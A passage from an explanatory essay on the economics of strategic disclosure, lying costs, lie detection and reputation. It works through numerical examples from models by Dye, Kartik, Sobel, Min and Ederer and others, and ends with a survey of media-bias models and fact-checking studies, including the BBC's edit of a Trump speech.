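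The same doubt lets a source hide bad news from an audience that decodes. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling fails when the audience is unsure whether the source knows anything. Suppose half of all restaurants are still waiting for an inspection and their quality averages 2.5. If restaurants with a C or a D stay silent, a decoding diner values a silent restaurant at (0.5 × 2.5 + 0.125 × 2 + 0.125 × 1)/0.75, or 2.17. A restaurant with a C, which is worth 2, therefore gains by staying silent even when nobody is naive. Decoding diners are still right on average about silent restaurants.

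Omission can achieve less than a lie, though, because the source can only use facts that exist. Suppose every diner believes displayed grades and reads silence as average, and a restaurant can now display a false A at an expected penalty of L. Silence carries no penalty and brings 2.5, whereas the false A brings 4 − L. The model therefore predicts:

| Penalty for a false grade (L) | D restaurant | C restaurant | B restaurant |
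|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | silent | silent | displays B |
| 1 to 1.5 | claims an A | claims an A | displays B |
| Below 1 | claims an A | claims an A | claims an A |

Sources can replace some of these lies with vague statements. A restaurant with a C can truthfully say "C or better", and naive diners will then value it at 3, so it lies only if L is below 1. A restaurant with a B lies only if L is below 0.5. A restaurant with a D has no useful true statement and still lies whenever L is below 1.5. Sources also lie less when they have more facts to choose from. A source that draws one ball from a yellow urn has an A only 10% of the time, but a source that draws 50 balls almost never needs to invent an A.

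Lying can become more attractive when people grow suspicious only of silence. If diners took a missing grade to mean D but still believed every displayed grade, a restaurant with a D would gain nothing by hiding it and would claim an A whenever L was below 3.

Some people dislike misleading others even with true facts. Farina and colleagues identified a group of sources who showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow. This group made up between 9% and 18% of sources in the treatments for which they give figures. In the treatment with three of ten balls, these sources earned 32 points a round, compared with 60 for those who always showed their best. Sources could not lie in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether people would rather mislead by selecting facts than by making false statements.

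### Competing sources and disclosure rules

Competition leads sources to reveal more facts, but it does not seem to make audiences more sceptical. Sheth also ran sessions in which two sources each drew a number and the audience named the source it preferred, which then had a 75% chance of being the one paid. With competition, sources revealed 41% of 2s instead of 25%, and 85% of 3s instead of 71%. The audience earned more, although its guesses about hidden numbers were no better. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a similar result for a single source that could disclose two facts. Sources disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected the audience to be suspicious if they revealed only one fact, but the audience was not.

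Competition between opposed sources can correct the beliefs even of people who ignore the fact that sources choose which findings to publish. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) analyse an audience that averages the true findings it sees. In their example, a fifth of all findings are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. Suppose two advocates each hold 100 such findings, and one wants the audience's average to be high while the other wants it to be low. The first publishes its 20 nines and the second its 80 fours, so the audience's average is (20 × 9 + 80 × 4)/100 = 5.

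This works because rare favourable findings have little influence. If each advocate gets half of the audience's attention regardless of how much it publishes, the nines count as much as the fours and the average becomes 6.5. Equal opportunities also may not produce the right answer if the two advocates draw on different kinds of evidence.

Mandatory disclosure solves the restaurant problem because every grade is then on display. It helps much less when a source can choose among many facts, because the source already shows as many as the rules allow. Simulations suggest that it would barely have helped even in Farina and colleagues' experiment, where each source had one ball and could show it. The correlation between colour and guess would have stayed at 0.32 or risen to 0.34, partly because the silence of reluctant deceivers had already been informative.

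Requiring more evidence looks better in theory. Raising the number of balls shown from one to three increased the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 when sources had ten balls, but did not increase it when they had 50.

Other rules restrict how a source may present what it discloses. Stiftung Warentest, a German organisation that tests consumer products, requires firms that advertise its verdict of "very good" to include the exact mark. Similarly, in most American courts defendants may refuse to testify, but those who do testify must face questions on everything relevant to the trial. As Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2018) note in an earlier version of their article, the judge in one such case wrote that the privilege to suppress the truth is not a privilege "to garble it".

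## What a source loses when a distortion is discovered

A restaurant deciding whether to display a false A grade weighs the extra customers against an expected penalty, and the pundit in Cohen and colleagues' model weighs votes against a reputational penalty r. Both models take the size of the penalty as given. In practice, it depends on how likely someone is to discover the distortion, what the source then loses, and whether the audience was already correcting for slant.

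### A penalty that grows with the lie

Kartik and colleagues model the effect of a penalty when everyone in the audience decodes the report. The source has a preference gap b and incurs a penalty of k(m − x)² for reporting m when the state is x, so a higher k means a larger penalty for the same distortion. For an analyst, k is higher if the employer pays more for accurate forecasts.

Suppose the audience subtracts a constant slant from every report. Raising the report by one unit then raises the audience's action by one unit, which is worth 2b to the source because the action is always b lower than the source wants. It also raises the penalty by 2k times the existing slant. The gain equals the added penalty when the slant is b/k, which is 0.2 if b = 0.1 and k = 0.5.

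If the scale starts at 0, the slant there is 0, because a source in the lowest state has no lower state to distinguish itself from and so no reason to exaggerate. The slant then rises quickly, reaching 0.10 when the state is 0.04, 0.15 at 0.13 and 0.19 at 0.41, and approaches 0.2 as the state increases further.

The same source would exaggerate much less to a face-value audience, adding only b/(1 + k), or 0.067. Each bit of exaggeration brings that audience closer to what the source wants, so the source gains less from the next bit. A decoding audience stays b below the source's target however much the source exaggerates.

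The source would be better off if it could stop. But if it reported 0.5 truthfully, the audience would subtract 0.2 and act on 0.3. It therefore pays the penalty every time just to be understood correctly. The penalty comes to b²/k, so a higher k costs this source less:

| Cost intensity k | Slant, face-value audience | Slant, decoding audience | Penalty paid, decoding audience | States that share the top report |
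|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.20 | 0.020 | above 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.05 | 0.005 | above 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.02 | 0.002 | above 0.97 |

The last column applies to a scale from 0 to 1. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* proves that no lying cost, however high, makes the source reveal every state on such a scale. The source has to inflate its reports, and near the top it runs out of room, so it gives the highest report for all of the highest states.

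Bertomeu and Cheynel distinguish a penalty on false beliefs from a penalty on false words, and the two affect a source facing a decoding audience differently. If the source faces a penalty of e(y − x)², where y is the audience's action and x is the state, it behaves like a source with no penalty and a smaller preference gap, b/(1 + e). With b = 0.1 and e = 1, the gap is effectively 0.05. The words are cheap talk again, and the source can credibly distinguish three ranges of the state instead of two.

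### When lies are sometimes detected

Discovery is usually uncertain, so suppose a distortion is exposed with probability p, and exposure undoes the persuasion and makes the source lose a further L. In the earlier three-item example, the source gains 0.357g by persuading face-value readers that + evidence was 0. Distorting therefore benefits the source on average if (1 − p) × 0.357g is greater than pL. With a 10% chance of exposure, L must exceed about 3.2g to deter the source. With a 50% chance, it must exceed only 0.357g.

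In some models, detection can deter lying even though L is zero. In *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov 2019), the source knows the state, a number from 0 to 1, and its preference gap is b. If it makes a false statement, the audience learns with probability p that the statement is false, but not what the truth is. Nobody fines the source or stops listening to it.

The audience believes every report that nobody has exposed. If it catches a false report below 0.5, it assumes that the state is 1, and if it catches one of 0.5 or more, it assumes that the state is 0. Full honesty is then possible for a wide range of p, the chance that a false report is exposed, provided that the source's bias b is at most 1/4. For b = 0.1, any p from about 4% to 98% works. For example, a source in state 0.3 would like an action of 0.4. If it reports honestly, its loss is 0.1² = 0.01. If it claims 0.4 and p is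 5%, it usually gets the action it wants, but one time in twenty the audience catches it and chooses 1. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 0.6² = 0.018, so honesty is better.

Very reliable detection breaks this arrangement because a source can lie in order to get caught. Suppose p is 99% and the state is 0.9, so that the source wants an action of 1. If it claims that the state is 0.1, the audience almost always catches the lie and takes action 1, so the source's expected loss is only 0.01 × 0.9² = 0.008. If the audience responded to that lie with 0, a source in state 0 would gain slightly by telling it. Honesty returns when p is exactly 100%. Balbuzanov notes that in real life people may be able to tell an obvious lie from a serious attempt to mislead, which would solve the problem. Allowing vague statements also solves it, since honesty is then possible for every p of at least 1/2.

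The model's weak point is its assumption that the audience reacts in an extreme way to a lie. In equilibrium nobody lies, so Bayes' rule barely restricts what the audience would think if it caught a lie. A more forgiving audience, which inferred 0.3 after catching a false report of 0.4, would deter lying much less.

### Why weak detection can produce more lies

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, reach a less encouraging result for a source that can commit in advance to how often it will lie, like the prosecutor who commits to an investigation. In their example, politicians always want a war, and voters want one only if it would be good. Suppose 100 out of 300 proposed wars would be good, and voters support a war if they think it at least as likely to be good as bad. Politicians describe the good wars truthfully and lie about some of the bad ones. Voters go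 along as long as no more than 100 lies remain unexposed.

Now suppose fact-checkers expose each lie with some probability. If politicians lied as often as before, voters would trust the surviving claims more than they needed to. Politicians can therefore add lies until 100 survive again:

| Chance of exposing a lie | Bad wars described as good | Lies exposed | Lies not exposed | Wars voters support | Correct decisions |
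|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 25% | 133 | 33 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 75% | 187 | 140 | 47 | 160 | 240 |

Raising the chance of detection to 50% doubles the number of lies and leaves voters no better off. By then politicians are already lying about every bad war, so voters benefit from any further increase. At 75%, politicians also describe about half of the good wars as bad. Voters support those wars anyway, either because fact-checkers expose the lie or because the claim "this war is bad" has become too unreliable to dissuade them.

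When this model has more than two possible states, detection does not change anyone's payoff, however accurate the detection is, because knowing that a statement is false no longer reveals which state is true.

The effect of detection depends heavily on how far the politicians can commit. In a version of Min and Ederer's model where the commitment binds a third of the time, voters' accuracy rises from 67% towards 75% as the chance of detection rises from 0 to 25%, then drops back to 67% and stays there until the chance of detection passes 50%. Min and Ederer contrast their main result with that of Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas (2018), who found that detection reduces lying when the source cannot commit at all. Luo and Rozenas, who also studied persuasion with lying, found lies only when the chance of detection was intermediate.

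A pundit is closer to Dziuda and Salas's source because no rule binds either of them, so the result about extra lies is a weak guide to punditry. Min and Ederer mention that Donald Trump made more than 20,000 false or misleading claims in his first term, at a rate that rose as fact-checkers paid more attention. This fits their model, but it would also fit a politician whose supporters did not mind the false claims.

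### Losing the audience's trust

The largest loss for many sources is that people stop believing them. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel studied an audience that does not know whether its adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy can build trust by telling the truth when little is at stake, then exploit it with one important lie.

Suppose, for example, that half of all analysts always tell the truth and the other half are biased and want investors to buy every share. Each analyst gives advice about one share today and another tomorrow. Each share is equally likely to be good or bad, and the analyst knows which. Investors learn whether today's share was good before they hear tomorrow's advice. A biased analyst's payoff from each share is the amount of money at stake times the probability investors give to the share being good.

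Tomorrow a biased analyst has no reason to protect its reputation, so it always says "buy". If investors think the analyst is honest with probability h, then after a "buy" they believe the stock is good with probability 1/(2 − h). That probability is 1/2 if they know the analyst is biased, 2/3 if h is 1/2, and 1 if they know the analyst is honest.

Suppose today's share is bad. If investors expect even biased analysts to tell the truth today, they will fully believe a "buy", so a lie earns the analyst 1 for each dollar at stake. The lie also lowers tomorrow's belief from 2/3 to 1/2, which costs the analyst 1/6 for each dollar at stake tomorrow, so telling the truth is better only if tomorrow's stakes are more than six times today's. If investors instead expect biased analysts to lie today, a "buy" raises their belief to only 2/3, and telling the truth would convince them that the analyst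 is honest. Lying is then better only if tomorrow's stakes are less than 4/3 of today's.

| Tomorrow's stakes compared with today's | What a biased analyst says about a bad share today |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.33 times | "Buy" |
| 3 times | "Buy" 55% of the time |
| More than 6 times | The truth |

An analyst in the last row will have a perfect record tomorrow and will then lie. A good record on small matters is therefore poor evidence of what a source will do when a lot is at stake.

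The example assumes that a "buy" on a bad share proves the analyst lied. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, studied advisers whose private information is sometimes wrong, so a lie can pass for an honest mistake. Suppose honest analysts misjudge one share in five. If investors expect biased analysts always to say "buy", a "buy" on a share that turns out bad lowers their trust from 1/2 to 1/6, rather than to zero. If investors expected every analyst to be honest today, they would see the bad call as a mistake that either kind could make, and a biased analyst could lie without losing any trust. Complete honesty today is therefore impossible in equilibrium, however much is at stake tomorrow.

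The two-period example also assumes that some analysts would never lie. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) drops this assumption. Its source dislikes lying, but never enough to stay honest with an audience that takes messages at face value. The audience doesn't know how strong this dislike is and can only try to infer it from past reports.

### Honest sources that hide the truth

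Concern for reputation can also make honest people misreport. Stephen Morris made this argument in *Political Correctness* (2001), about an adviser who has the same goals as the decision-maker but might be mistaken for a biased one. In the example above, honest analysts say "buy" half of the time and biased ones say it every time. Until the share's quality becomes known, even a true "buy" lowers investors' trust from 1/2 to 1/3. An honest analyst who wants investors to listen in the future may therefore advise against a good share.

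*Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) shows why proof may not solve this problem, even though a fact that anyone can check should be credible whoever reports it. In the model, an adviser may have found a verifiable fact and can disclose it or stay silent, but cannot invent one. Biased advisers may be more likely to have found one, for instance because they looked harder.

Suppose half of advisers are unbiased, and 30% of the unbiased ones have found a particular fact, compared with 60% of the biased ones. If everyone who had the fact disclosed it, an adviser who disclosed it would seem unbiased with probability 0.3/0.9, or 33%, and one who stayed silent with probability 0.7/1.1, or 64%. If advisers care enough about seeming unbiased, both kinds stay silent. Orzach gives an example in which the decision-maker then makes the wrong choice, although the decision-maker and both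 kinds of adviser would have preferred the right one.

The effect reverses if unbiased advisers are more likely than biased ones to have the fact. Silence then looks suspicious, so advisers who care strongly about their reputations all disclose. Orzach's other remedy is to have advisers commit to a disclosure rule before they see the data, as researchers do when they register a study in advance. Anyone who refused to promise full disclosure would look biased.

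As evidence that self-censorship happens, Orzach cites a survey in which 91% of psychology professors said they were at least somewhat likely to self-censor in their publications. He also cites the economist Roland Fryer, who says that Harvard colleagues warned him his career would suffer if he published a finding of no racial disparities in the police's use of high-level force. Neither piece of evidence shows that the professors feared being taken for biased researchers, as the model supposes. They may have feared hostility for other reasons.

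### When exposure does not deter

A penalty can fail because the audience never hears about most of the lies. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026), a seller of refurbished phones knows which ones are bad and can describe them honestly or claim they are in excellent condition. The website publishes an honesty score that rises when the seller describes a bad phone honestly, falls when a lie is discovered, and does not change when a lie goes undiscovered.

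Suppose the seller lies about half of its bad phones, and the site discovers 30% of the lies. Out of 100 bad phones, the record contains 50 honest descriptions and 15 discovered lies, so the score settles at 50/65, or 77%. Buyers who take the score at face value think the seller is honest about 77% of bad phones, when the true figure is 50%.

The paper's default values include the 30% discovery rate and a stock in which 30% of phones are good. With these values, the seller does best by lying about exactly half of the bad phones, and sells to 42 of every 100 visitors. If buyers knew the discovery rate and corrected the score, the seller could sell to at most 30, so the undiscovered lies missing from the score raise sales by 41%. Arcaklioglu and Eksin chose the values for illustration and did not estimate them from a real marketplace.

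They also asked whether the seller should build up a good score and then exploit it, as Sobel's enemy does. If the score adjusts slowly, no such cycle does better than keeping the score at one level. In their simulations, cycles did better when demand was seasonal. This fits the two-period example, where the analyst saves a lie for the day with the higher stakes.

An audience that hears all of a source's reports may still be unable to interpret them. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, consider a source that sends endless reports on one question, such as whether a drug works. Each piece of its evidence is right 75% of the time. A good source passes the evidence on, while a malevolent one, which wants people to make the wrong choice, reverses every item. If three-quarters of the reports are favourable, either the drug works and the source is good, or the drug doesn't work and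 the source is malevolent. The audience cannot tell which, however many reports it receives. Someone who starts out 90% sure that the source is good, with no opinion about the drug, ends up 90% sure that the drug works.

Letting people check the truth does not stop distortion, because only people who are unsure will check. Suppose a wrong decision means a loss of 1 and a fact-check means a loss of 0.2. Someone who is 90% sure expects to lose only 0.1 by not checking, so they don't check. Only people whose belief is between 20% and 80% check. The malevolent source loses some influence but still does better by reversing its evidence than by telling the truth.

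Cheng and Hsiaw find that reputation can work where optional fact-checking does not. In this version of their model, everyone eventually learns the truth and judges the source by it. A source with a weak wish to mislead then behaves like a good one, and a source with a strong wish misleads people anyway. A source in between stops misleading people in this way, to protect its reputation, but does not become honest. It babbles instead, sending messages that carry no information, and the audience may learn less than it did from a source that sometimes misled it.

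Exposing a lie may also fail to hurt a source because the audience does not mind being lied to. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested this in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), using claims that Trump made in the 2016 campaign. Fact-checks made people's factual beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had minimal effects on how people rated him or whom they planned to vote for. However, most voters had already chosen a side, which made it hard for a single correction to change their votes, and the results don't show how repeated exposure would affect a less familiar candidate.

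### Fact-checking politicians

Politicians seem to respond to the threat. In *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), Nyhan and Jason Reifler report an experiment with 1,169 state legislators in nine American states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact was active. Before the 2012 election, they sent a randomly chosen third letters about the damage a bad fact-check could do to their reputation and chances of re-election. Another third received letters that did not mention fact-checkers, and the rest received nothing.

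During the campaign, about 1% of the legislators who had received the warning got a negative PolitiFact rating or had the accuracy of a statement publicly questioned, compared with 2% to 3% of the others. The proportional drop is large, but it rests on only a couple of dozen cases. The comparison also counts only falsehoods that were exposed, and warned legislators might have avoided exposure by making false claims where no journalist would notice them.

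An experiment in Italy came closer to measuring what politicians say. In *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2022), Andrea Mattozzi, Samuel Nocito and Francesco Sobbrio worked with the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica and randomised which members of parliament it fact-checked. Politicians whose false statements it exposed made fewer incorrect statements for several weeks afterwards. They made fewer statements that anyone could check, rather than replacing the false ones with true ones, much as a restaurant with a C might stop claiming an A and say "C or better" instead.

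The American letters and the study of Trump's claims seem to conflict, because legislators avoided false statements even though voters barely punished them. But in Cohen and colleagues' formula, the penalty that matters is the one the source expects. State legislators may overestimate how much voters care, or worry more about donors, colleagues and local reporters. They are also less well known than a presidential candidate, so one bad story could make up much of what a voter knows about them.

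### The BBC's edit of a Trump speech

In October 2024, shortly before the American presidential election, the BBC's current-affairs programme *Panorama* broadcast a documentary that distorted a speech by Donald Trump by selecting and joining his genuine words. Trump gave the speech on 6 January 2021, before his supporters attacked the Capitol. The documentary joined two passages he had spoken more than 50 minutes apart, so that he appeared to say that he would walk to the Capitol with the crowd and that they would "fight like hell". It left out the point at which he told the crowd to protest peacefully.

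The audience learned of this in November 2025, more than a year later, when the *Daily Telegraph* published parts of a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee. Within a week the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, had resigned. The BBC apologised to Trump but refused to pay compensation. In December 2025 Trump sued the BBC for $10 billion in a federal court in Florida, and the BBC said it would defend the case.

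The institution lost a great deal, but it is less clear that r was high for the people who made the edit. The two people who resigned ran the organisation and had not edited the programme, and the edit was discovered only because of a leak. If the person who chooses a distortion expects someone else to bear the penalty, even a large one may deter very little.

The BBC and Trump also disagree about intent. The BBC said the edit had unintentionally given the impression of one continuous passage and of a direct call for violence. Trump's lawsuit says the BBC deceived viewers deliberately. The edit alone fits both accounts, just as a failed "buy" recommendation in Bénabou and Laroque's model could be a mistake or a lie. A series of errors would be stronger evidence, because honest mistakes should favour both sides while a biased source's errors should mostly favour one. Prescott's memo alleged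 a wider pattern of bias, and Turness denied that BBC News was institutionally biased. But critics who search for errors in one direction will find a one-sided list even if the source is honest, so a fair test would have to sample the BBC's reports without choosing them for their errors.

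## What media-bias models predict about slanted news

A fair sample of an outlet's errors could show that it slants the news, but not why. Cohen and colleagues' pundit slants to win support for a candidate. News organisations also have to hire journalists, keep readers and deal with governments and lobbies, and economists have modelled how each of these pressures could cause slant. Supply-side models attribute slant to the people who make the news or put pressure on those who do, while demand-side models attribute it to what readers like or believe.

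### Journalists who want a front-page story

*Persistent Media Bias* (Baron 2004) traces slant to journalists' careers. Suppose a newspaper investigates whether a food additive is harmful, and readers think there is a 20% chance that it is. The journalist finds evidence of harm 80% of the time if the additive is harmful and never if it is safe. An honest newspaper would print a warning 16% of the time, and every warning would be true.

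But a warning can reach the front page, while a story reporting no danger rarely does. Suppose the journalist writes a warning in a quarter of the cases where the investigation found nothing. Warnings now appear 37% of the time (0.16 + 0.25 × 0.84), and only 46% of them are true. Readers in Baron's model know how much freedom the paper gives its journalists and correct for it, so their beliefs are right on average. The slant still changes what they do. Someone who takes a precaution whenever they think the risk exceeds 30% now takes it 37% of the time instead of 16%. Baron also finds that if these readers vote on regulation, slant makes the rules stricter on average.

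Sceptical readers pay less for a newspaper, so an owner who cares only about profit needs a reason to tolerate slant. In Baron's model, the reason is that journalists accept lower wages in return for the freedom to write stories that get noticed. He points out that American reporters earned $39,160 on average in 2002 and public relations specialists earned $46,590, but that gap could have many other causes. Competition from a less slanted newspaper may force an owner to control journalists more tightly, but it does not drive slant out of the market, and competing newspapers can be more slanted than a single one.

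### Governments that buy silence

In the model of Besley and Prat (2005), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, news outlets cannot invent stories. Either they hold proof that the government is bad or they hold nothing. A bad government can pay each outlet to suppress the proof, in cash or through favours such as a helpful regulation. Silence is expensive because an outlet that refuses while all the others accept has the scandal to itself and wins the whole audience. The government must therefore pay every outlet as much as the story would be worth to a monopolist. It silences the press if

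n × T × A < R

where n is the number of outlets, A is the revenue from being the only one with the story, T is what it costs the government to pass one unit of benefit to an outlet, and R is the value of staying in office. If A is $10 million, T is 2 and R is $100 million, silencing four outlets costs $80 million, and the government pays. With five or more, silence would cost at least as much as office is worth, and the outlets publish.

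Suppose half of all governments are bad, and the press obtains proof in 60% of those cases. If the press is independent, voters replace 30% of governments, which raises the chance of a good government in the next term from 50% to 65%. If the press is silent, voters replace none. These voters lack information but hold no false beliefs, unlike the credulous citizens in models of state propaganda.

Besley and Prat cite a study of Peru under Alberto Fujimori, whose regime kept written and videotaped records of its bribes. It paid the media about a hundred times as much as it paid judges and politicians. The payments show that the media's silence was valuable to the regime, but not whether more outlets would have prevented it. Besley and Prat also consider politicians who become more corrupt when they expect no exposure. In that case, a country may have no scandals because a very independent press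 deters corruption or because a very obedient one hides it.

### Interest groups and the fear of taking sides

A journalist who wants to look neutral can mislead people without favouring either side. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro 2016) models a voter who must choose a policy on a scientific question with two possible answers. The journalist knows whether the evidence is clear or mixed. When it is clear, the interest group on the losing side can pay for a counterclaim, for example by finding a credentialed expert, and voters cannot tell the claim from a fact.

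Some journalists are "captured", meaning that they report only their own side whatever the evidence. Readers of a one-sided story can't rule out that its writer is captured, so journalists who want readers to trust their future work also report the other side's claims.

Suppose the evidence is clear 90% of the time. One journalist in ten is captured, one in ten always reports the facts as they are, and the other eight care about their reputations. If counterclaims are cheap enough, the losing side always makes one. The result is:

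| | Reputation-minded journalists stick to the facts | They print every counterclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Stories that give both sides | 9% | 81% |
| One-sided stories that are right | 95% | 74% |
| Voter's expected squared error | 0.07 | 0.24 |

A voter who read nothing would have an expected squared error of 0.25. The voter in the last column knows how journalists behave and interprets their stories correctly, but the stories contain hardly any information. Stronger scientific evidence may not help, because the more convincing a one-sided story would be, the more the losing side gains by preventing it.

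Shapiro's remedy is for journalists to reveal their politics. If readers know that a reporter votes Republican, they will not suspect the reporter of working for Greenpeace for writing that the evidence for climate change is clear. *The New York Times* forbids its journalists to wear campaign buttons and warns them about bumper stickers on the family car, but in the model such rules can make reporting less informative. Disclosure helps less with stories that favour the reporter's own side, because readers still suspect bias in those. Shapiro finds that the main predictions hold when many outlets compete.

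Climate coverage fits the model in several ways. In 1998 a plan leaked in which a representative of the American Petroleum Institute proposed recruiting and training five scientists to talk to the media. One of its measures of success was the percentage of articles that raised questions about climate science. Shapiro cites research finding that 69% of American television news broadcasts on human-caused climate change between 1995 and 2004 gave the two sides roughly equal attention. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* counted articles in 30 selected news sources and found 2,482 associated with climate contrarians and 2,463 with climate scientists. An article may mention a contrarian to refute them, so the counts measure how visible the two groups were, not how favourably the press treated them.

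The review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* describes similar false balance in coverage of a September 2025 announcement on paracetamol and autism, with stories presenting the US president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. But a president's claim is news whether or not it is true, so these stories don't necessarily show that journalists feared seeming partisan.

Shapiro also reports that Americans who follow the news more closely know many more uncontroversial facts but are not much more likely to believe in global warming, and that acceptance of climate change is higher in countries whose media do not report sceptics' claims. He calls this evidence only suggestive, and admits that a model in which voters often learn nothing is too extreme, because the public did eventually accept that smoking causes cancer.

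### Readers who like to be agreed with

Outlets can also slant the news because readers enjoy the slant. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) imagine two stories about a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%, neither of which contains a false statement. One, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", leaves out the earlier rate and quotes a gloomy economist. The other, "Turnaround in Sight", leaves out the current rate and quotes an optimistic strategist.

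Readers in their model dislike slant, but they also dislike news that contradicts what they believe. If φ is the strength of the wish for agreement and χ the strength of the dislike of slant, the newspaper earns most with

slant = φ / (φ + χ) × (readers' belief − evidence)

Suppose the evidence points to economic growth of 3% and readers believe it is 1%. If φ and χ are equal, the newspaper slants its coverage by half the difference, suggesting growth of 2%. A second newspaper changes only the price, because its best strategy is to give the same readers the same slanted coverage. If readers care only about accuracy, φ = 0 and even a monopolist gives them unslanted news.

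Competition makes slant worse when readers disagree. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly between −2% and +2%, and the evidence points to 0. A monopolist aims at the middle and reports 0. Two competing newspapers move apart, because readers who see a big difference between them are less likely to switch over price. Each slants towards a belief 1.5 times as extreme as its most extreme reader's, −3% for one and +3% for the other. Their reports fall halfway between those beliefs and the evidence, at −1.5% and +1.5%. A single owner of both papers would have no reason to slant them that far.

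Someone who reads two newspapers with opposite slants can still recover the truth. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that newspapers slant by leaving facts out, so one omits bad news, the other omits good news, and together they print everything. If both slanted the same way, reading both would reveal no more than reading the less slanted one.

### Readers who want the truth

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, show that outlets may tell readers what they already believe even when readers want only the truth. Readers don't know which outlets are good, so they judge an outlet by how well its reports match their existing beliefs.

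Suppose the truth is either A or B, and readers give A a probability of 0.8. Half of all outlets are perfect, meaning they always know the truth. The other half are ordinary and receive evidence that is right 90% of the time. If readers expect honest reports, they expect a perfect outlet to report A 80% of the time and an ordinary one 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). After a report of A, they believe the outlet is perfect with probability 0.80/(0.80 + 0.74), or 0.52. After a report of B, that probability is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.26), or 0.43. An ordinary outlet whose evidence says B is therefore tempted to report A.

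The temptation disappears if the truth always comes out. An ordinary outlet that sees evidence for B, and shares its readers' view that A is likelier beforehand, thinks B is true with probability 0.18/0.26, or 0.692. A report that matches the truth leaves readers with a belief of 0.526 that the outlet is perfect, while a wrong report reduces it to zero. Honesty therefore brings 0.692 × 0.526, and pandering brings 0.308 × 0.526:

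| What the outlet reports | Readers' belief that it is perfect, if the truth never comes out | Expected belief, if the truth always comes out |
|---|---|---|
| B (honest) | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| A (pandering) | 0.52 | 0.16 |

If the truth never comes out, ordinary outlets cannot always report A, because readers would then know that any report of B came from a perfect outlet. In the most informative equilibrium, ordinary outlets report A 23% of the time when their evidence favors B. They then report A 80% of the time overall, just as perfect outlets do, so readers learn nothing about quality from either report. Ordinary outlets gain no trust from this slant, and their accuracy drops from 90% to 88% overall and from 90% to 69% when the truth is B.

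If the truth sometimes comes out, and the outlet's payoff rises in proportion to readers' belief in its quality, pandering declines as follows:

| Chance that readers learn the truth | B evidence that ordinary outlets report as A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 30% or more | none |

In the face-value model, the source wants people to hold a particular belief, and the fear of discovery restrains it. This outlet doesn't care what people believe about A and B. It slants its news because readers may take an accurate but surprising report as a sign of incompetence. Cohen and colleagues assume that an accurate report carries no reputational penalty, but here an accurate report of B lowers the outlet's reputation from 0.50 to 0.43. Making reputation more valuable would therefore restrain their pundit but not this outlet, unless the truth also became more likely to come out.

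Competition can lead an outlet to report honestly. Suppose each rival that follows up the outlet's story gives a reader an independent 10% chance of learning the truth. With three rivals, the chance is 27%, and the outlet still slants its story slightly toward what readers believe. With four, the chance is 34%, and honest reporting is its best strategy. This works only if the rivals have separate owners. If one company owned them all and readers judged its outlets together, a correction by one would damage the others' reputations, so they would all repeat the original story.

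Readers with opposite beliefs can also keep an outlet honest. If half of them expect A and half expect B, every report that pleases one group disappoints the other, so the outlet does best to report what its evidence shows. Two outlets may instead divide the readers between them and each pander to one group. The model does not predict which outcome will occur.

### Trust in like-minded sources

Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 2002 survey in which nearly 30% of conservatives, but less than 15% of liberals, believed all or most of what Fox News said. Liberals trusted National Public Radio more than conservatives did. People would answer this way whether they wanted news that agreed with their views or news that was accurate, so we cannot tell from the survey which of these two demand-side explanations is right.

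Their model covers a single story, while Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2023) study how trust develops over many in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*. People in this second model check each source against their own reasoning, which is weak and slightly biased, though they think it is unbiased.

Suppose a conservative's own conclusions correlate only 0.10 with the truth and 0.05 with the conservative party line. A perfectly accurate source would then correlate 0.10 with those conclusions, and a source that only repeated the party line would correlate 0.05. Someone who knows the first figure but not their own bias will conclude that the partisan source has an accuracy of 0.5, where a perfect source has 1. An unbiased source with a real accuracy of 0.4 would correlate only 0.04 with their conclusions, so it would look less accurate than the partisan source, which contains no information.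 A source that repeated the liberal line would seem to be wrong more often than chance.

The bias matters so much because people judge sources by their own reasoning, which is unreliable. Gentzkow and colleagues find that exposure to a wider range of sources may not reduce disagreement, and that competition between outlets can increase both slant and disagreement. Their results differ from those of Gentzkow and Shapiro's earlier model because readers in that model sometimes learn the truth, while readers in the newer one never do and have only their own judgement to go on. The viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN learned from it, which suggests that people do not dismiss everything they hear from the other side.

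### Hopeful stories

*News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2024) adds another reason for slant. Outlets in the model supply both facts and a narrative, an account of which causes matter, and they keep people's attention by giving them hope. People accept the narrative and then apply Bayes' rule correctly within it.

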